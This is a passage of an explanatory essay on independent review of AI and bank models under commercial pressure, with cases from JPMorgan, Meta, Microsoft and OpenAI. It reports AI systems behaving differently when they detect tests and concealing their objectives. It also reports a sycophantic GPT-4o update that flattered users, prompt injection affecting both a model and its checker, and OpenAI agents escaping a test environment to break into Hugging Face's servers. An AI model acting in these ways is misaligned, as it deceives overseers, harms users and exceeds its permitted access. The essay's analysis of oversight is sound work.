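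Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. Measured awareness was 1% to 2% in an earlier Claude model and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour.

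Anthropic treats the problem as unsolved. In prospectus passages quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

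In 2025 Anthropic responded by making its test scenarios more realistic. The lender can do this with little effort by mixing real complaints, in their usual format, into the normal flow of work. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and Hobbhahn sees no clear remedy that doesn't risk hiding this awareness instead of reducing it.

The lender can also sample 500 live letters and compare their error rate with the test result. If the assistant fails on 0.2% of test complaints and 2% of live ones, the test was a poor guide, whatever the reason. This check is less useful to an AI company that wants to know whether its model would help build a weapon, because the company cannot wait for live failures.

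### More systems than reviewers can handle

Surveys show that banks' model review work is growing. For *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, Moody's and Risk.net surveyed 79 model risk leaders in early 2026. Every bank had more models than two years earlier, and 17% of investment banks had over 50% more. In McKinsey's survey, the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation over the next year.

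Risk.net's study of 44 banks, summarised in *Model Risk*, found that model risk teams are taking on more AI work without more resources. Banks of all sizes told ProSight they had too few staff, and respondents who wanted to expand validation named cost (69%) and talent (55%) as the main barriers. Specialist skills are even scarcer. McKinsey found that 25% of European banks had teams dedicated to validating generative AI and agents, 18% had specific validation standards for generative AI, and 4% had built dedicated tools.

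Even modest growth in requests quickly builds a backlog. Suppose the lender's reviewers can complete 60 reviews a year, and requests rise 10% a year from that level. After three years, about 38 systems would be waiting, or nearly eight months' work. Product teams will notice the delay long before then and look for ways to avoid the queue.

An AI system can escape validation if a bank doesn't class it as a model. In ProSight's survey, 87% of banks validated AI systems at least sometimes when they classed them as models, but 60% never validated those they classed as "non-model tools". The share of banks that list AI systems in a separate inventory rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Among respondents, 42% never validate the systems listed there and 38% do so only sometimes.

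These figures are for banks, not individual systems, so they don't show what share of AI systems is reviewed before launch. McKinsey and Moody's sell services or software for this work, and model risk staff have an interest in reporting that they need more colleagues. But ProSight's finding on separate inventories is more believable because it doesn't make the people who reported it look good.

More staff would help, and so would fewer reviews of trivial models. Banks in Risk.net's study complained that lower-risk models get too much attention. Without hiring anyone, the lender could move one reviewer from yearly checks of its mail-routing tool to customer-facing systems awaiting review.

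### Automating the review

Software can also do part of the work. McKinsey estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. According to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, almost a third of the banks in Risk.net's study had partly automated their generative AI testing, but few let an AI judge sign off a model alone.

Meta has gone much further with its product reviews, which cover privacy, safety and other risks in new features as well as in AI. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents describing plans to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a product update before it could reach billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision"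 listing risks and requirements. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements and launches. People would review projects that involved new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback, but the product team would decide when to ask for a human review.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview reported by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and any issue that the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

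The two accounts differ more on who notices an unusual project than on the technology. Software that applies human-written rules can be excellent at finding known problems. If the small-business lender had used a form with fields for every region of use and every region in the test data, the software would have found the missing region in the spring. But it can check only what the product team enters. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

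In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cited a New York Times report. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that replacing bespoke manual reviews with a consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

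AI may not have been the main cause of the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the reported parts of Protti's memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The cuts seem to have been in teams that handled Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, under which the company paid $5 billion and agreed to independent audits every other year until 2039.

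Protti (2026) made Meta's fullest case for using AI in risk review in March, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and its experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms. AI now does a first pass in most cases and can find problems while engineers are still writing code. Experts check its accuracy and focus on new or serious risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade at Facebook, had similarly told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks on it.

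The argument for speed and consistency is convincing, but Protti gave no figures on how many risks the new process misses or how many the old one missed. Large enough audits could supply them. Suppose Meta automates 20,000 reviews a year and experts recheck a random 300 without finding a mistake. By the same arithmetic as for the lender's clean test, up to 1% of the automated decisions, or 200 a year, could still be wrong. Cutting reviewers also leaves fewer people to recheck decisions and write rules for risks nobody has seen yet.

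### When the reviewer and the system share a model

A second copy of a model can repeat the first one's mistakes, as the miscounted withdrawal period in Huyut's experiment suggested. If the assistant makes errors in 200 of 10,000 letters, a checker that misses 10% of the bad letters would let 20 through. A copy of the assistant's own model might miss 70% and let 140 through.

Using the same model for the assistant and its checker creates other risks too. A supplier's update can change both at once, so the checker may stop detecting an error just as the assistant starts making it. Hidden instructions in a customer's email that work on one copy will probably work on the other. If a model conceals some of its behaviour, a second copy may be poorly suited to detecting it.

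AI companies face this problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, and the company told investors that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that work, Nolan reported. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its August report on the risks of Claude models. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but Claude is too close to the subject for it to count as independent challenge.

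Even a checker from another supplier can miss the assistant's mistakes if both models learned from similar text. The lender can measure this overlap by testing each checker on errors the assistant made, since invented errors may be easier to spot. It has 24 letters from the first review in which the assistant gave the wrong deadline. Suppose the assistant's own model passes 17 of them as correct, another supplier's model passes 6, and a short program that recalculates the dates passes none.

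## How does commercial pressure weaken a review?

A reviewer can find a serious defect, document it well and still see the system launch, because every week of delay costs the firm money. Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost a firm $6 million in delay and cut the chance of a serious failure from 4% to 1%. If a failure would cost the firm $100 million, the testing would save it 3% of that, or $3 million, on average. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the firm launches.

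A failure would also cost customers and other outsiders a further $300 million, which changes the answer.

| Whose losses count | Loss if the system fails | Average saving from testing | Cost of testing | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's | $100 million | $3 million | $6 million | No |
| Everyone's | $400 million | $12 million | $6 million | Yes |

The testing is worth twice what it costs, but the firm gets only a quarter of the benefit. A reviewer who considers only the firm's interests would reach the same conclusion as the product team and approve the launch without the testing, even if the reviewer were fully independent of that team. To object, the reviewer needs a standard that counts outsiders' losses. Fines and lawsuits can also shift some of those losses onto the firm. In this example, the firm would choose to test if a failure cost it more than $200 million.

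Real firms don't know these probabilities. The product team can usually put a figure on a week's lost sales, while the reviewer has to defend an estimate of something that may never happen. Experience also tends to make the product team look right. Even without the extra testing, a launch has a 96% chance of going well, so the chance of ten good launches in a row is about 66%. Managers who had watched those ten launches could easily conclude that the reviewer worries too much.

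### Ways around a reviewer

A short deadline is often enough to weaken a review, and direct orders to approve a model are rare. The lender's reviewer needed 299 cases without a failure to show an error rate below 1%. If checking them takes three days and the product team allows one, the reviewer can check only about 100. If none of those fail, the report can truthfully say that the reviewer found no errors, but the result rules out only error rates above 3%.

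The product team also controls much of what the reviewer sees. Schuett lists the criticism that, under the three lines model, the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Even complete information can arrive too late. If the lender's team sends all 2,000 test results on Thursday evening for a Friday launch, the reviewer can do little with them.

A team can also narrow the scope of a review. It might ask the reviewer to assess only a small change to the assistant's instructions, arguing that the reviewer has already approved everything else. Ten such changes can each pass without anyone reviewing the assistant that results from all ten.

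A team can avoid the review altogether by calling a launch a test, a pilot or a preview. If the lender ran a "pilot" of its loan system on 500 businesses in the new region, the businesses it wrongly rejected would still have no loan. Tests on real users are sometimes the only way to learn how a system behaves, and a small test limits the damage, but a pilot needs its own approval, with a limit on its size and an end date.

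Finally, reviewers can weaken their own findings without any action by the product team. Suppose executives have overridden eight of a reviewer's last ten objections. Each objection takes a week to write up and antagonizes a colleague, so the reviewer starts to grade high-severity findings as medium, or mentions them in conversation but leaves them out of the report. Executives then have fewer objections to override, and the firm's records look better than before. Reviewers who have grown too close to the product team may not feel overruled, because they have come to agree with it.

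### When independence fails

Firms usually guard against commercial pressure by separating reviewers from the people they review. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, used a mathematical model of a trading floor to work out when this separation fails.

In their model, a trader picks one of two investments with the same average value. The riskier one gains more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. Each succeeds in only one of two equally likely states of the world. A public signal indicates which state is coming and is right more often than not. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier investment even when the signal points to its failure.

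A risk manager then approves or refuses the trader's choice. Approving it uses up capital he could have given to other traders, and he learns the cost of that capital only after she has chosen. He approves if his own expected reward exceeds that cost.

The paper uses only algebra, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time and currently favours the safer investment. The trader gains $100,000 if the safer investment succeeds and $400,000 if the riskier one does. The risk manager gains $100,000 whichever investment succeeds, and his cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. He therefore approves the safer investment 70% of the time and the riskier one 30% of the time.

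The trader's expected reward is the chance of approval, times the chance of success, times what success pays her:

Safer: 0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $49,000

Riskier: 0.3 × 0.3 × $400,000 = $36,000

She proposes the safer investment. If she had not needed approval, she would have compared $70,000 with $120,000 and chosen the riskier investment. So the risk manager improves her choice mainly because she anticipates what he would refuse. Small changes to the example remove this effect.

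| What changes | Chance he approves the riskier investment | Her reward from the safer one | Her reward from the riskier one | What she proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | $49,000 | $36,000 | Safer |
| Success on the riskier one pays her $600,000 | 30% | $49,000 | $54,000 | Riskier |
| Success on the riskier one pays him $200,000 | 60% | $49,000 | $72,000 | Riskier |
| The signal is right only 60% of the time | 40% | $36,000 | $64,000 | Riskier |
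| She offers him a favour worth $45,000 for approving it | 75% | $49,000 | $56,250 | Riskier |

The second row is the most troubling for a firm that has separated its reviewers properly. The risk manager's pay and judgement have not changed, but the trader now has so much to gain that a 30% chance of approval is worth taking. Landier and colleagues show that riskier investments generally have the same effect, because they raise the possible gain while the trader's losses stay at zero. At an AI company, a launch that could win a whole market would similarly strain a review process that had worked well for routine updates.

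The third row is the standard argument for paying reviewers differently. It would apply to an AI company's reviewers if they held shares and a successful launch would raise the value of those shares.

The favour in the last row may be a better-paid job on the trading side, as in Landier and colleagues' example, rather than a bribe. The lender's reviewer who hopes to join the product team next year is in the same position. Landier and colleagues also mention Jérôme Kerviel, who once worked in the back office of the French bank Société Générale and later lost it about €5 billion as a rogue trader. The bank's inquiry described collusion by a middle-office employee who handled his trades.

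One possible remedy in the model is to make approval more costly when the evidence is unfavourable. In the second row, an extra charge of $10,000 for going against the signal would cut the risk manager's approval of the riskier investment from 30% to 20%. The trader's reward from proposing it would fall to $36,000, so she would go back to the safer one. Landier and colleagues prove that a large enough charge always works in their model. In practice, UBS, a Swiss bank with heavy losses on US mortgage investments, had passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting for risk.

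The equivalent for an AI launch might be a rule requiring more testing and a more senior approver after a bad early test result. This rule would work less well for a new kind of system, because early results are less reliable for predicting how it will behave.

Landier and colleagues support their mathematical model only with anecdotes from the financial crisis. They also assume that the trader and the risk manager have the same information. Product teams usually know more than their reviewers, so real reviews may be easier to defeat than the model implies.

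### JPMorgan's risk model, 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. That figure comes from *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The office had bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

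One control on the office was a limit on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day, except on its worst days. A VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means losses should exceed $100 million on no more than about one day in twenty.

On paper, the bank had a second line, an independent Model Review Group, to judge its VaR models. It also had a standard for that work, since the Federal Reserve and OCC had published their guidance on effective challenge nine months earlier.

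In January 2012 the office's trades pushed VaR over both the office's limit and the bank-wide limit. The office had a new VaR model under review that would produce lower numbers. Senior management temporarily raised the bank-wide limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from the new model, according to *CIO Task Force Update*, a presentation the bank gave later that year. The executives were relying on an approval that the reviewers had not yet given.

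The traders also pressed for approval. On January 23, the trader who supervised the model's developer told him by email to "keep the pressure" on the reviewers, according to the model appendix of the bank's January 2013 task force report on the losses, which Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes. The group approved the model about a week later. According to the Senate report, the office's VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were no safer than before.

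The model had obvious weaknesses. The developer had never built a VaR model before, and the bank had not given him the extra support he asked for. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. An internal review group called this process "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

One spreadsheet contained an error that made markets look half as volatile as they were. It divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 4% to 5%, it gave 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%, instead of 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 22%. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but could not determine by how much.

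The task force found some evidence that the pressure had made the reviewers hurry, and that they may therefore have been more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws. *CFO* reports that some of the investment office's own risk staff did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and that their new chief risk officer "was learning the role" while the traders built the positions.

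By the Senate's figures, those positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. Management stopped the trading on March 23, and in May the bank went back to its old VaR model.

The consequences were unusually severe for a model review. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a regulatory filing, reported consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The bank had replaced the managers responsible for the losses and recovered as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. The board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay, from $23 million to $11.5 million. It also asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and clarified to management how much independence and standing it expected risk staff to have.

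Nobody can say how much of the $6.2 billion a better review would have saved, because the faulty model did not choose the trades and the office breached other limits that should also have stopped it. But a correct VaR would probably have kept the office over its limit in February, when most of the losses were still avoidable. The reviewers could have exposed the problem with little effort by asking the traders to rebuild a single day's figure by hand.

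### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Under the name Sydney, the chatbot soon generated messages to a New York Times columnist declaring love for him and a desire to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India had seen similar behaviour months earlier.

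The two companies had a joint review body for such launches, the Deployment Safety Board. In a policy document for the UK government, Microsoft said the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through this process.

The document does not mention that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in a 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which they discussed on the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft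 ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

OpenAI's board learned of the test by accident, when Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then later confirmed that they had. It had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may well be true of the feature's first two years, but readers could not have learned from the statement that GPT-4 was involved by the end.

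The published accounts don't establish why Microsoft skipped the review. The obvious explanation is that it was racing to release a chatbot before its competitors, but the team may also have sincerely believed that a small test didn't count as a release. The joint board's rule referred to a model's first release, and Microsoft's spokesperson stressed to Semafor that the company was still testing the chatbot. A rule covering any use by people outside the two companies would have been harder to interpret as excluding such a test.

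Unlike a bank's second line, the board also served two companies, which weakened it because the one that wanted to launch could do so without the other's help. Microsoft still launched Bing worldwide a few months later, and the accounts describe no penalty for anyone who bypassed the board. Reviewers at both companies could reasonably have concluded that the board's approval was optional.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

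On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A week later, OpenAI described its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its written guide to how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy. But the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test before deployment measured sycophancy, so there was no standard for it that a model had to meet.

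Before the launch, the update went through automated tests, a trial with a small number of users, and hands-on sessions with expert testers. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI launched the update even though its experts were uneasy, because their unease was the only reason to hold it back. In *2nd May 2025*, the developer Willison (2025) called this the biggest miss, because the company had trusted its automated tests and user trial over its experts. OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call".

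The decision looks more reasonable given the company's position at the time. A firm that stopped every launch because something felt off would launch very little. But the user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's trials also measure these ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in the trial because of the fault the reviewers needed to find.

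The pressure OpenAI describes came from a measure of how much customers liked the product, and its account does not mention a deadline or a rival. Such a measure is hard to argue with when the objection is only a feeling. The testers were also experienced model designers, closer to a first-line check than to an independent second line. Independence would not have helped them much unless they could also turn their unease into a test. For example, they could have asked the old and new versions to respond to 200 bad plans, such as quitting a job in a rage, and counted how often each version encouraged the user, which would have taken a day or two.

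The review also had a narrower scope than the launch. OpenAI often tests small changes separately and then combines them into one update. It suspected that several changes that had looked beneficial separately had together made the model sycophantic. It had evaluated the combined model, but its tests did not check for sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. An easy reversal limits the harm from a mistake, which weakens the case for a long delay before launch, but it doesn't help someone who acted on the model's advice over the weekend.

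OpenAI promised that problems such as deception and personality could block future launches, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and specific tests for sycophancy. The promise addresses the fault directly, but it leaves open who would have the standing to insist on a delay when the metrics are good.

### Shorter tests and faster rivals

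In a July 2024 story that the Sun Journal also carried, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests on GPT-4 Omni, the original GPT-4o. The tests were meant to catch catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

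The testing took just one week, according to the headline in The Decoder, a German technology publication. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

The Decoder suggested another possible explanation, that management thought the fears about current models were exaggerated. In 2019 OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and two students matched its performance a few months later. Managers who remember a false alarm like that may set a short test for reasons unrelated to sales. But this doesn't easily explain the party invitation, which suggests that the leaders expected only one result. The people running the tests would have known that.

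Further reports in April 2025 described much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI than in the GPT-4 era. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on catastrophic risks, replied that automation had allowed OpenAI to strike "a good balance", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

He has a point, since calendar time is a poor measure of testing. Software can run 10,000 prompts overnight, which would once have taken a team weeks. Automation saves less time on faults nobody has thought of, because someone has to notice them first. Human testers had sensed a problem with the sycophantic update released later that month, but the automated tests had not caught it. One failure can't show that the balance was wrong in general. OpenAI could have strengthened its reply by publishing how many serious faults its testers found in each week of earlier,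 longer reviews. If they found nearly all of them in the first week, a shorter review would miss few of them.

Competition worsens the calculation at the start of this section. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities. Careful risk management takes time, so a firm that does it misses more opportunities when its rivals move fast. Each firm that abandons it speeds up the race for the rest, and all the firms end up worse off even though each chose rationally.

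Suppose the firm in the earlier example has one rival in the same position. Three weeks of testing still saves each firm $3 million on average, but the cost of the delay now depends on what the rival does.

| What the rival does | Cost of delay to the firm | Saving from testing | The firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for three weeks too | $2 million | $3 million | Test |
| Launches now | $6 million | $3 million | Launch |

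Each firm will test if it expects the other to, but if each expects the other to launch without testing, both will do so, although both would be better off if both had tested. Even a false rumour of a rival's launch could therefore end testing at both firms. A rule that required both to test would remove the fear of falling behind, and Bouvard and Lee argue that such effects support regulating risk management.

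OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. The argument for this clause is that holding back a model does less good once a similar one is available. But a second unsafe model can reach new users and fail in new ways, and a reviewer would have to judge the combined effect of both models when the product team was most anxious to catch up.

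## What lets reviewers delay or stop a launch?

A reviewer can delay or stop a launch only if the firm has given someone the power to do so and the people who want the launch can't easily take that power away. A firm can give its second line the right to advise, a required sign-off, a veto that only named people can override, direct access to the board, or a combination of these. Suppose the small-business lender's reviewer objects on Thursday to Friday's launch of the loan system in the untested region.

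| Power | What the objection does | Who can launch anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Informs the product team | The head of the product team |
| Required sign-off | Leaves the launch without a signature it needs | Anyone the rules allow to sign in the reviewer's place |
| Veto with a named override | Stops the launch | Only the named person, such as the chief executive |
| Direct access to the board | Informs the directors without going through executives | The executives, unless the board steps in |

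### How each power fails

Advice fails when the people who receive it can ignore it without consequence. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months before the breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter to the company from twenty House Democrats. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The letter cited The New York Times and was reported in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). OpenAI has since replayed the incident through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the advice was worth taking, although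 a known incident is easier to catch than a new one.

A required sign-off is stronger because the product team can't launch on its own word. It still fails if the firm treats silence as consent. If the lender's software counts three days without a reply as approval, a reviewer with five systems in the queue will approve some by accident. It also fails if the reviewer's manager can sign instead, or if so many departments have to sign that each assumes another has checked the tests. Reviewers can also sign under pressure, as JPMorgan's Model Review Group may have done in 2012.

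When a reviewer has a veto, only people the firm has named in advance can overrule it, so they can't blame the process afterwards. This does little good if the named person has the most to gain from the launch. A team may also argue that the veto doesn't apply, which might explain how Microsoft came to test GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Reviewers may also come to see a veto as too drastic to use. If nobody at the lender has used it in five years, teams may be fixing problems early, or reviewers may be afraid to use it. The lender could find out by counting how many high-severity findings teams fixed before launch and how many were still unfixed at launch.

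Access to the board helps reviewers when the executives are the problem. But a board that meets every three months can't rule on a launch that is days away unless it has a way to act between meetings, and most directors will depend on someone else to explain the tests.

Going to the board can also be risky for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that after a major security incident he shared a memo about weak protection against espionage with the company's board, and got an official HR warning for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who recounted this in his newsletter *OpenAI #8*, had seen no denial, but the account is Aschenbrenner's own. The risk would be lower if the lender's head of model risk met the board's risk committee every quarter without other executives present, because raising a concern there would be routine and wouldn't look like an accusation.

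### Authority to pause

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposed three tests of whether a company's safety commitments would survive commercial pressure. Sharma asks whether anyone has the authority to pause a launch, whether the company has the money to sustain the delay, and whether bypassing the rules has consequences. The tests are one expert's opinion and nobody has measured how well they work, but a board can apply them by asking for a few documents.

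On authority, Sharma wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. The person who overrides a pause should be identified, with reasons on record, before the release. A reason written a month after a successful launch is likely to be influenced by the success. If the lender's chief executive overruled the reviewer, the record might look like this:

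| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | No test covers applicants in the new region |
| Decision | Launch in all regions on Friday |
| Decided by | Chief executive, Thursday at 4 p.m. |
| Reason | A competitor opens there next month |
| Limits | No more than 200 decisions in the new region, with staff rechecking every rejection |
| Expires | After 30 days |

Writing down the reason for overriding reviewers doesn't prevent a bad decision, but it forces a lender's chief executive to notice when that reason is about a competitor rather than whether the system works. The board can later compare a few years of overrides with what happened next, although one launch that went well would prove very little. The records become useless if every reason is "business need", so the lender should require each reason to address the reviewers' objection.

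A reviewer's authority to pause a launch also depends on when they get the evidence. The Federal Reserve describes effective challenge as running through a model's whole life, starting with development. A ten-day review could begin only once the product team has handed over its complete test log. Late paperwork would then delay the launch instead of shortening the review, as it does when the launch date is fixed, so the team would have a reason to send everything early.

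### Money to sustain the delay

A firm may give its reviewers every formal power to delay or stop a launch but be unable to afford either. Sharma suggests that before the company approves a launch, the finance chief model how a 90-day delay would affect its cash, its forecasts to investors and people's pay, as well as which computing bills would continue and what it would owe customers. Sharma proposes the 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for delays.

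Suppose each day of delay costs the lender $20,000 for computing capacity it has already reserved and $30,000 for temporary staff to assess applications by hand. A 90-day delay would cost $4.5 million. If the lender has set aside $1.5 million, the money runs out after 30 days. Gathering and testing data from the new region takes six weeks, a delay that would cost $2.1 million. The reviewer has the authority to demand the tests, but the lender has set aside $600,000 too little to wait for them. The lender could have avoided much of this cost in the spring by reserving the capacity from a later date and promising nothing to customers until the review was complete.

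Reviewers also need their own budget. If the head of lending pays for their tests, that person can end a review by refusing to pay, without anyone overriding it. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance mentions this only briefly, noting that a bank's procedures can specify what resources go to monitoring and control.

Reviewers' pay is harder to get right. A bonus that depends on launches gives them a reason to approve models, while a bonus for each finding gives them a reason to report trivial defects. The lender can avoid both problems by paying a fixed salary and basing raises on whether auditors later judge the reviews to have been sound. A later section describes an experiment on how auditors' pay affects what they report. The pay of anyone who can override a veto matters just as much. Even with well-designed pay for reviewers, the lender would gain little if the chief executive could override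 them and would lose a $2 million bonus by waiting until next quarter.

### Consequences for bypassing the rules

When management bypasses a safeguard, Sharma wants the matter to go promptly to the responsible board committee, followed by a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for whoever was responsible.

Many firms punish people only after something goes badly wrong, which is too late to deter much. Suppose a manager can earn $100,000 for launching on time by skipping the review, but would lose $500,000 if the launch failed seriously. With a 4% chance of failure, the expected penalty is only $20,000, so skipping the review pays. If the firm instead charges managers $150,000 for any bypass and detects 80% of bypasses, the expected penalty is $120,000, which exceeds the bonus. This rule works because it also penalizes managers whose launches go well, though they will feel that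 it is unfair.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce the rules against the most senior people. Sharma cites Anthropic's proposed charter, which would let a trust elect most of the board. To enforce the trust's terms in court, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the case. Few investors could do that, so most would depend on others with the right to sue. Companies that buy AI can get some protection by contract. Sharma recommends that they negotiate for notice when promised safeguards materially change and, where feasible, the right to end the contract.

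### Does it matter whom reviewers report to?

Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. There is a good case for this view. JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders and still approved a badly flawed model. A more careful colleague of the traders might have caught the flaws. The guidance stresses technical knowledge and modelling expertise, which are both scarce, and a small bank with three people who understand its models can't easily move one of them to another department. Separation also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Landier and colleagues' model, a risk manager outside the trading team stops deterring risky proposals once the trader has enough to gain.

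Separate reporting lines are meant to keep reviews rigorous. Someone has to decide how many days a review gets, who carries it out and who is promoted that year. If the head of lending decides all three, reviews of lending models will probably become less rigorous over time, even if nobody orders it. A bank can also check reporting lines before a launch, whereas it may discover how rigorous a review was only when the model fails.

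The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Federal Reserve's sentence is about the quality of validation. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers both notice the missing region, but one reports to the head of lending and the other to the chief risk officer. Their validations are equally good, but if the head of lending asks them to drop the finding, only the first reviewer has to refuse their own boss. Under the same guidance, reviewers should have standing and influence as well as expertise, so a rigorous report that nobody has to act on doesn't meet its standard.

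If a bank relies only on the rigour of its model reviews, someone outside the review has to be able to recognise that rigour. US bank examiners now have less scope to criticise these reviews. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported that risk managers had warned that the US was replacing supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise independence. Internal auditors can check whether reviewers ran the tests they promised, but they work for the same bank as the reviewers.

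Separate reporting lines eventually meet, usually at the chief executive, so they escalate a dispute but don't settle it. They are still worth having for the loan system, because whoever decides will hear the objection from someone who doesn't work for the head of lending. For the tool that routes internal mail, a careful check by a knowledgeable colleague would be enough.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

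In the summer of 2026, a similar dispute arose at OpenAI over whether reviewers should work inside the teams that build the models. The company's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president role. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that the new role put one executive in charge of both research and safety teams.

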